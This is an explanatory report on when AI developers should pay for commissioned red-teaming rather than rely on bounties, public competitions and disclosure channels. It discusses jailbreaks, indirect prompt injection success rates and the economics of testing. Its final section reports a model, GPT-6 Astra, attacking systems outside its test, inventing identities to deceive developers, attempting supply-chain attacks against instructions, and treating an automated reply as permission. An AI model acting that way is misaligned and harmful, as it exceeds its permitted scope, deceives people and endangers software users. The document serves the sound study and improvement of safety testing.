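# When an AI developer should pay for independent red-teaming

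## What is the difference between a commissioned red team and open disclosure testing?

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its developer can fix weaknesses before somebody exploits them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" model the behaviour of the Soviet Union while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security borrowed the idea, and AI companies then adopted it from computer security, so loosely that definitions still differ. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, defines red-teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

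Most red-teaming targets safeguards, which are measures that stop a system from giving harmful help or taking a harmful action, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, or account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system past its safeguards. For example, a library's chatbot might be trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. It refuses when a reader asks for the murderer's name, but when the same reader asks for a programme note for a school play of the book, the note names the murderer. The second request is a harmless jailbreak. If the same wording worked for every novel in the library, it would be a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines as a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards across many prompts or tasks.

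A commissioned red team is an outside team paid for its effort, whether or not it finds anything, under an agreed scope, access, period and form of report. In open disclosure testing, staff, volunteers, users or bounty hunters choose what to try and report what they find. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that the most ambitious AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. It is harder to decide when a commissioned team is worth the money. The question tends to come up when a system enters a new capability area (something it can newly do, such as speak, run code or give expert help in biology) or when its deployment scale grows, meaning the number of people and tasks it serves and how widely it is available. In both cases the developer is worried about residual flaws, the ones that remain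 after the testing done so far.

### How outside testing began

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company had made only preliminary risk assessments for two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex. Red-teamers of the DALL-E systems found a class of requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment.

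OpenAI made a larger effort for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. Starting in August 2022, it recruited 41 researchers and professionals in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. They tested early versions of the model and versions with safeguards still under development, in several rounds so that each could test what OpenAI had added since the last. According to the case study in *What is Red Teaming?*, the exercise directed later safety research, but the testers did not cover every risk and some of the risks they identified remained.

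OpenAI used to select testers separately for each major launch. In 2023 it announced the Red Teaming Network, a standing list of experts it could call on at any stage of a product's life. OpenAI told applicants that it would pay them for time spent on each project, that as little as five hours a year would be useful, and that the work would fall under a non-disclosure agreement.

Other companies were trying different mixes of testers at about the same time. Before Microsoft built GPT-4 into Bing, more than 20 of its own specialists probed the raw model, with help from a few national-security experts. More than 50 specialists then attacked the Bing application in weekly sprints. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 with biosecurity experts, whom it taught to jailbreak its models.

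### The range of arrangements

A developer can now choose among at least seven arrangements, and the large companies use several at once. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a call for researchers to test unreleased models, lists internal testing, the Network, outside testing organisations, and the American and British government institutes.

An internal red team is a group of the developer's own employees assigned to attack its systems. A disclosure programme lets outsiders report flaws at any time, usually without pay. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine permit public disclosure and three accept anonymous reports, but many researchers did not know which channels existed. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each finding that the developer accepts. A public challenge is an event with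 a closing date in which outsiders search for flaws. Attendees of DEF CON, a hackers' convention, have attacked a range of models in this way, and in 2021 Twitter held the first contest for finding bias in an AI system, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025).

Other testers work under individual agreements. Besides networks of contracted experts, there are specialist firms and non-profit groups, such as METR, which measures how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models. Practice varies by contract, so the table shows the usual pattern.

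| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | What the money buys | Access | Before or after release | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Developer | Effort (salaries) | Deepest, including raw models | Both | Developer |
| Disclosure programme | Reporter picks the target; the channel's owner decides what it accepts | Usually nothing | Public product | After | Often the reporter, under the channel's rules |
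| Bug bounty | Developer, through its rules | Accepted findings | Usually the public product | Mostly after | Reporter in some schemes; private schemes may require silence |
| Public challenge | Organiser | Winning findings (prizes) | Organiser's interface, occasionally more | Mostly after | Depends on the challenge's rules |
| Network of contracted experts | Developer, often with room to explore | Effort (hours) | Early versions, with or without safeguards | Both | Mainly the developer |
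| Specialist firm | Agreed with the developer; the firm often picks its methods | Effort (fees or free use of the model) | Early versions, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Mostly before | Firm, once the developer approves |
| Government institute | Agreed with the developer | Effort (public staff) | From ordinary access to internal documents | Both | Depends on agreements that outsiders rarely see |

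The access column somewhat overstates the access contracted testers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators of advanced models get the same public access as ordinary users. A few get more, and the deeper experiments have mostly involved government institutes. OpenAI is one of the more generous developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (snapshots of the model in training) as well as the final launch candidates.

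Ahmad and colleagues describe a drawback of earlier access. Testers who get a model without safeguards can see the underlying danger early enough to influence training, but their findings may be obsolete by the time the finished system ships. Only the released product has every safeguard in place, including account monitoring and the enforcement of usage rules, and by then the public is using it. Outsiders doing open disclosure testing mostly have to wait until that point, because they need a released product to test.

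The term "third-party" can mislead because it has a narrow and a wide sense. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) calls a company's staff first-party testers and classes OpenAI's Network and the UK institute as second-party. Longpre reserves "third-party" for users, journalists and researchers who don't need anyone's invitation. Companies usually also apply the term to firms they have under contract. This wider sense is more common, and it covers any examination of a model, or of the developer's claims about its safety, by an outside body.

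### Paying for effort and paying for findings

The most important difference for a spending decision is how much a developer learns when no flaws are reported. A bounty pays for findings, so a developer that receives no reports learns very little. The safeguards may have held, but it may also be that nobody skilled enough tried, or that somebody found a flaw and posted it on social media or kept quiet. A commissioned team is paid to work through an agreed scope, so its report provides some information even if it found nothing.

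Some invented numbers make the size of the difference visible. Suppose a developer thinks it an even bet that a system has a certain kind of serious flaw, and hires a team that would find such a flaw seven times in ten. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23.

With a bounty, the developer has to multiply the seven in ten by the chance that someone equally able put in equal work and would have sent in a report. If that chance is one half, receiving no reports lowers the probability only from 0.50 to about 0.39. If nobody tried, the probability stays at 0.50. The developer of a public product will seldom know which case applies.

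The rules of a bounty add to the uncertainty. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers, among other things, attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf. Jailbreaks as such are out of scope, and a hijack must succeed at least half the time to qualify. One that works 40% of the time would not qualify, though it could do a lot of damage in a widely used agent.

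A bounty with narrowly defined terms is closer to a commission. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set the model, the product, the application dates and the task, which was to get five biosafety questions answered with one universal jailbreak. It offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the program into an ongoing private one, raised the reward to $50,000 and kept the requirement that participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company that picks its participants and runs the platform can presumably see how many of them tried and how hard, and so learn something if they fail, but it cannot require them to keep trying when early attempts go badly.

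A commissioned team's report of no problems is also limited evidence, and its value depends on what the team did. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Engagements ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions did little more than invite testers to make the system misbehave, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Two exercises could test the same system for the same class of harm and still give testers almost entirely different tasks, and no exercise can show that a system is free of harms its instructions left out.

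Effort matters as much as scope. OpenAI cites a test by the UK institute of models' hacking ability, in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off at the highest budget. The test measured what models could do, not how well safeguards held, but effort matters when testing safeguards too. A report of no problems means little unless the reader knows how much work went into looking for them. If a commissioned report leaves out the hours, methods and access, its reader learns little more than they would from a bug bounty that received no submissions.

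A commissioned team collects the same fee whether it coasts or works hard, and the developer has to judge its effort from a record of what it tried. Prizes avoid this problem, but they also cost money. Google paid $12 million in a single year to researchers who found flaws in its software, according to Longpre. Most of that presumably had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how much a successful scheme can cost. Someone must also read the submissions, reproduce them and decide which ones count. The cost of a bounty rises with the number of flaws people find, whereas both sides can agree on the price of a commission in advance.

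Payment alone also doesn't determine whether a tester is independent. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, some decline it, and no payment depends on the result. But assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, so a group that declines the fee may still be less free to speak than a user who posts a complaint. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose the "external" assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and sometimes held a veto over unfavorable findings. Any of those terms can create a conflict of interest, though the fee is the most visible.

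### What an outside assessment is for

Red-teaming is one of several services that outsiders can provide to a developer. The Frontier Model Forum, in a later report on third-party assessment, groups these services by function. Confirmation means checking the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or following its argument from evidence to conclusion. Robustness means examining the same safety claims with different methods, which the outsider normally chooses. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

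Red-teaming belongs mainly under robustness, where the Forum places "adversarial testing", its term for structured attempts to get around safeguards as a malicious user might. It can also be a form of supplementation. The chemists and nuclear specialists who tested GPT-4 supplied knowledge that OpenAI did not have in-house, and Ahmad and colleagues count domain expertise among the four purposes of external red-teaming, along with discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards and independent assessment. OpenAI now uses "red teaming" somewhat more narrowly, for attacks on safeguards, and uses "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which specialists judge how much a model could help a novice.

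Paying outsiders to confirm a developer's own findings is different from paying them to attack a model. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could run that experiment. OpenAI ran it in-house and asked outside assessors to review the method and results. The assessors weren't trying to break a safeguard, but their recommendations changed the final procedure.

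An audit differs from both because it is an outside check of whether a developer follows its stated rules, and it need not involve attacking anything. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the developer, could do both red-teaming and auditing. Wood and Duggan, quoted in a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, warn against treating a red-team exercise as an audit, because people who feel they are being graded may share less about the system's weaknesses.

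## What does open testing find, and where does it stop?

A developer can look for flaws without commissioning an outside team by using its own staff, software that generates attacks, and outsiders who pick their own targets. These cheaper methods find many flaws, so a commissioned team is worth paying for only if it finds something they miss.

### Staff and automated attacks

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's internal AI red team, which had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team starts from the harm a failure could do in a particular product and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it. A model that summarises patient records therefore gets a different test from the same model sold as a writing assistant.

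Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and some of the flaws had little to do with AI. A video-processing application used an outdated piece of ordinary software through which an attacker could have reached internal systems. Microsoft updated the software and isolated it. Other tests required more patience than skill. To check an image generator for gender stereotypes, testers sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

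Software now does much of that repetitive work. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT generates variations on an attack, runs them and scores the answers, so a tester can estimate how often a failure occurs as well as whether it can occur. Microsoft's testers built it because they had too many products to test by hand. Automated scoring works for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and in several operations they had to ask specialists how dangerous an answer was. This evidence comes from Microsoft's case studies of its own work, which can't show how many flaws its testers missed.

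Anthropic has automated attacks as well. Its work on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, gives a good idea of what automated attackers can and can't replace. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and trained the filters on the results. Anthropic also tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, as it reports in a post about the same project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them.

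A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) still concluded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that developers also need regular human red-teaming. A developer that relies on synthetic tests can overfit, meaning its safeguards improve on the test cases without getting much better at stopping new attacks. Some of the automated tests also depend on earlier human work. To compare filter designs, Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had produced. Software now does most of the varying and repeating of known attacks, which once took people weeks, but people still devise many of those attacks.

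### Bounties and public competitions

The best evidence on testing by crowds comes from Anthropic's bounties and from competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest of Gray Swan's 2025 competitions, which the UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored.

| Exercise | Effort | Prize money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
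| Anthropic's invited bounty, over two months | About 183 active testers, roughly 4,700 hours | $95,000 paid; up to $15,000 a report | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 339 testers, roughly 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | Four entrants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's agent competition, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 testers, 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | Over 62,000 successes, with all 22 models affected |
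| Anthropic's bounty on its production filters, reported January 2026 | Roughly 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | Up to $35,000 a report | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak |

In the first bounty, testers had to find a single jailbreak that would get a model to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. The testing cost about $20 per hour, before staff time. The filters seem to have held up well, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

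Anthropic then reduced the refusals and opened a public demo for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four entrants got through all eight questions. A five-day demo would have missed these failures. The prizes may have contributed to the late successes, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day. Anthropic points out that the demo was in some ways easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told testers at once whether they had succeeded and nobody patched the filters during the week.

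Cunningham and colleagues report several later rounds of testing. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such flaws in the older filters in 695,000 attempts. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Against the filters that Anthropic built for production, testers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts, so the rate per thousand attempts fell from 0.019 to 0.005.

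The counts are small, though. An intermediate design had a rate of 0.0088 per thousand. If the production filters were no better than that, and flaws turned up independently of one another, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.74 finds on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be

e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48.

Anthropic can't tell from the bounty whether its production filters are more robust than the intermediate ones. The evidence that they are more robust than the older filters is stronger but not conclusive, because at the older filters' rate, the same number of attempts would produce one find or none about 12% of the time.

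The intermediate design is also the clearest case of bounty hunters missing jailbreaks that others found. They made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

In Gray Swan's competition, testers tried to make AI agents break their instructions in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping or handling medical records. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of misbehaviour the organisers specified. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect prompt injections, in which the agent picks up an attacker's instructions from a web page, email or file, succeeded in 27.1%. More capable models were not reliably harder to break.

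The competition also produced a test that developers could reuse. The organisers picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Most models failed on nearly all tasks within 10 to 100 tries per task. A small commissioned team would struggle to produce so many working attacks, or to show how well they carry over from one developer's model to another's.

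Such competitions have since become routine. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a follow-up in which 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. To keep the comparison fair, the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models that had it, so the results may not apply to those models with reasoning on. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty on agents in the form customers use.

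OpenAI's $500,000 challenge of August 2025 instead invited the public to find new kinds of flaw in the company's two gpt-oss models. The topics included deception, cheating on tasks, leaking data and hiding abilities during tests. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the invitation but objected that OpenAI had asked for novel flaws without making clear which ones it already knew about or what it had done about them. The challenge also put little emphasis on familiar harms such as misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Because anyone could already download the models, OpenAI could not withdraw existing copies if an entrant found something serious.

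OpenAI's biology bounties add little to the public evidence because their confidentiality terms cover every prompt and finding, so outsiders learn only what the company releases.

### Why the findings fall off

Ordinary software has a longer record of bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public schemes on HackerOne, the platform that later hosted Anthropic's bounty. Most schemes received a burst of valid reports in the first weeks and then fewer and fewer. On average, the number fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On this curve, a scheme that received 100 reports in its first week would receive about 57 in the fourth week, 40 in the tenth and 21 in the fifty-second. Some schemes did not follow this pattern. Valid reports to Twitter stayed almost constant, for example, and those to VKontakte, a Russian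 social network, peaked months after launch.

One reason for the decline is that each researcher runs out of ideas. The frequency with which a researcher reached a k-th finding in the same scheme fell as k^(−1.85), while the researcher's total reward rose as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives the expected payoff:

k^(−1.85) × k^1.40 = k^(−0.45).

By the tenth finding it had fallen to about a third of its level at the first. For a researcher who moved between schemes, the same calculation gives k^0.19, which rises slowly. It therefore made sense for researchers to collect the easier bugs and move on. New schemes also drew people away from old ones. For each additional scheme that opened in a month, each existing scheme received about one fewer report.

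Newcomers matter for the same reason. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a scheme with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many findings. This may be partly because popular products attract more researchers and also contain more bugs, but it also fits their explanation that each person brings a different mix of skills and habits and soon exhausts what that mix can find. They advise companies to spend money on recruiting people who have not yet tried the product, rather than on keeping those who have done well, and to publicize major updates.

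AI developers release new models often, and each release gives earlier participants something new to attack. But Maillart and colleagues note that choosing participants costs money and shrinks the pool, which is a problem for a private bounty such as the one OpenAI has run since July 2026. If OpenAI keeps inviting the same people, a fall in reports may reflect who was invited more than how many flaws the model has.

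### What crowds leave untested

Testers concentrate on what earns rewards. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful reports in their bounty had mainly exploited the marking scheme. Many of the answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. In later rounds Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for narrower ones, which presumably led testers to spend less effort on the latter. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, had already complained about this emphasis in 2025, arguing that an attack that works on only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. The first bounty did pay for partial successes, but its headline result was about universal jailbreaks.

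Developers also have to guess how much a crowd has tested. Anthropic invited 405 people to its first bounty, and fewer than half became active, which it defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Anthropic could estimate their hours because it could monitor their accounts, but its 90% confidence interval still ran from about 3,200 to 7,400 hours. Developers also can't learn much from an hour count about which attacks people tried, and a developer that only publishes an email address has no such count.

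Someone has to sort through the submissions. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28 reports as not applicable. In the 2026 Gray Swan competition, 67,634 submissions remained after the organisers removed duplicates, and about one in eight succeeded. Automated judges can do most of the first sorting, but they make mistakes. The grader in Anthropic's demo refused to mark 10% of the answers to one question. Some participants in Anthropic's bounties may not have been red-teaming at all, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only users whom the filters had blocked often enough. Free access to a model is useful for other purposes, and Anthropic changed how it granted access to prevent such use. Language models will probably add to the sorting work, because they make it easy to write a plausible report of a flaw that does not exist.

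Most outside testers can't start until a model is released to the public. Earlier access is possible, since the 2025 agent competition included several unreleased models. But a competition exposes a model to thousands of strangers, and a developer may not want that before it has finished the model's safeguards.

Rare expertise is harder to get from a crowd. Anthropic's first cohort included professors and experienced red-teaming contractors, but the bounty tested whether they could get an answer past the filters, not whether the answer would help somebody build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading had trouble telling harmless knowledge from information that somebody could act on, and a skilled jailbreaker with no training in biology can't make that distinction either.

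### Reporting a jailbreak in August 2026

An uninvited tester who finds a serious jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reviewed the reporting channels that existed in August. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

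Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted to take part. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings by criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose flaws without its permission, even after it has fixed them. It isn't clear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

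Anthropic treats jailbreaks for hacking differently. Its channel for Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. The company set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its hacking abilities, days after launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two channels differ more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk.

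Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google says such flaws are a poor fit for a disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on the feedback buttons in its products, where users can't describe a method and get no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's record gives each side some support. Further testing exposed two kinds of weakness in its older filters, and the company had to redesign them, which was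 a bigger job than patching an ordinary bug. The new design initially cost 50% more to run. But the redesign began with the attacks that testers had found, so a long repair is a poor reason to refuse reports of a flaw.

There are better arguments for confidentiality. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, criminals can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some restriction is necessary, but they object to restrictions that never end. There is also a case for secret grading, since testers readily exploited the marking scheme in Anthropic's first bounty. But the developer is grading reports on its own safeguards, and it looks better if it gives them low grades. A company could publish what counts as a severe flaw and keep the answer key secret. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers sample questions with their marking criteria, and the quality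 of submissions improved.

A less admirable reason for a company's silence may be fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of known risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence, so a company may prefer not to acknowledge reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible motive but do not show that it explains any particular company's silence.

Researchers also take legal risks, because probing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who do this in good faith. Existing promises may not cover jailbreaking, because they usually apply to security programmes that exclude it.

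### Which limits a developer can repair

Many of these faults would cost a developer little to fix. It could keep a reporting channel open all year, acknowledge the reports it receives, extend its safe harbour to jailbreaks, and let researchers describe a flaw in general terms after a fixed period. It could also reward partial jailbreaks, bring in new participants with each model release, and log how much effort they put in. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the industry to set up a clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard and notify every affected developer. Their model is CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. A clearinghouse would need several companies to cooperate, but a developer can improve its own rules without waiting for one.

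Better rules would bring in more reports, but nobody would have to test the dull or difficult parts of a system. The only universal jailbreak of one of Anthropic's filter designs took 100 hours to find, by the finder's estimate. Few people will spend that long on a prize they may not win, but a developer can pay a team for the hours. It can also pay a virologist to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and give a small group under contract an unfinished model that it would not open to public testing.

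The pattern that Maillart and colleagues found also applies to commissioned red-teaming. A team of five will run out of ideas too, probably sooner than a crowd of 2,000. If the five have the same skills as the bounty hunters, the developer is mostly buying more of the kind of testing it already has.

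## What have independent testers found that developers had missed?

In 2024, outside experts OpenAI had recruited to test GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as an example of red-teaming that uncovered a new risk. OpenAI allowed only preset voices in the product and added a filter that ends the conversation if the model uses any other voice, but the model itself still had the fault. OpenAI's own staff would probably have found the problem too if they had talked to the model for long enough.

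Later cases are better evidence of what outsiders add, because the flaws were harder to find. Most of the detailed ones come from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which test models at public expense under voluntary agreements. Their results can show what skill, access and independence add to a developer's own testing, but not what payment adds, because developers don't commission the tests. A few results from non-profits and firms that work with developers give some evidence about payment.

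The table gives the terms of six exercises. The details come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model.

| Tester and target | Who paid | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on ChatGPT Agent | US government | July 2025 | Early access, then the released product |
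| AISI, on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK government | May to August 2025, with roughly weekly meetings | Prototype safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies; account bans switched off |
| AISI and CAISI, on Anthropic's jailbreak filters | Both governments | About a year, with daily contact at critical times | Early filters, unprotected and protected models, design documents, live filter scores |
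| AISI, on GPT-6 Astra | UK government | Before the September 2026 release | Model without its hacking filters, including its written reasoning |
| Apollo Research, on GPT-6 Astra | Not stated; OpenAI offers all its assessors payment | Three days | Near-final model, with visible reasoning on two of the days |
| Gray Swan, on GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Version with safeguards on |

### Two minor bugs in ChatGPT Agent

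ChatGPT Agent browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, including on sites where the user has logged in. CAISI found two new flaws in it. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product would block an attack. They then found they could get around those protections by combining the flaws with an indirect prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it at once, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

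CAISI's team needed both its specialists in ordinary computer security and its specialists in AI agents. A software specialist working alone might have reported two minor bugs and moved on, while someone who only knew how to hijack agents might never have looked for them. A bounty hunter who stopped after finding the bugs would have had little to submit. CAISI's testers could keep going because they weren't paid per finding, and a commissioned team could do the same.

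It is less clear that the testers had to be outsiders. OpenAI employs both security engineers and people who attack its models, and could put them on one team. Its staff also had access to ChatGPT Agent, which CAISI used to help find the flaws. The case is good evidence for using mixed teams and giving them time to pursue an unpromising lead, whether or not they work for the developer.

### What testers can do with deeper access

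AISI's work on biological misuse was longer and more in-depth. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI could then attack them again. The testers could read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, which helped them see why an attack had succeeded or failed. OpenAI also turned off individual protections so that the testers could test the others separately.

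AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to train its filters further. OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to test its monitoring system. AISI found several configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without moderation, which it would have missed if it had tested only the model instead of the whole product.

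The government testers found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's filters could not detect, and Anthropic restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack. It patched other flaws individually. The testers also built software that improved a weak attack step by step until it became a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had let them practise on an unprotected model before protected ones, and gave them a list of known weaknesses so they would not waste time rediscovering them.

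Real attackers have none of these advantages. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. A count of flaws from a test with deep access therefore overstates the immediate danger, but the test also shows the developer which protections would fail if an attacker got past the others.

By the end of the exercise, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that it would probably catch and ban an attacker who tried. That is plausible, but AISI worked with account bans switched off, so the exercise did not test whether a ban would come before an attacker succeeded.

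Two other outside groups looked for biological risks in ChatGPT Agent, and their results show how much testers' skill and access affect what they find. According to VentureBeat, 16 members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked the product, and 16 of their attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, focused on how useful the answers would be to someone planning harm. Two of its virologists spent about ten hours questioning a version that did not refuse requests. They concluded that it gave a clearer path to potential harm than earlier models, partly because it could find obscure publications and handle several parts of a task at once.

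The ChatGPT Agent system card reports that the product appeared to change partway through SecureBio's assessment. It began answering after a single short burst of reasoning, and its scores on part of the test fell below those of an older model. Outside testers can't solve this problem themselves, so a developer that pays for a test of an unfinished system needs to keep it unchanged during the test, or at least tell the testers when it changes.

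### GPT-6 Astra, tested from inside and outside

The clearest example of an outside test contradicting the developer's own is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and AISI both tested whether the model, when stuck on a hard hacking task, would attack systems that were off limits.

OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. It put a second copy of the flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model was not supposed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

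AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It invented identities to deceive developers and tried to get malicious code accepted into open-source software, a supply-chain attack that would spread the code to everyone who uses the software. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

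AISI published further results on September 28. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. It isn't clear why Astra's rate is so much higher than the 12% in the system card. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

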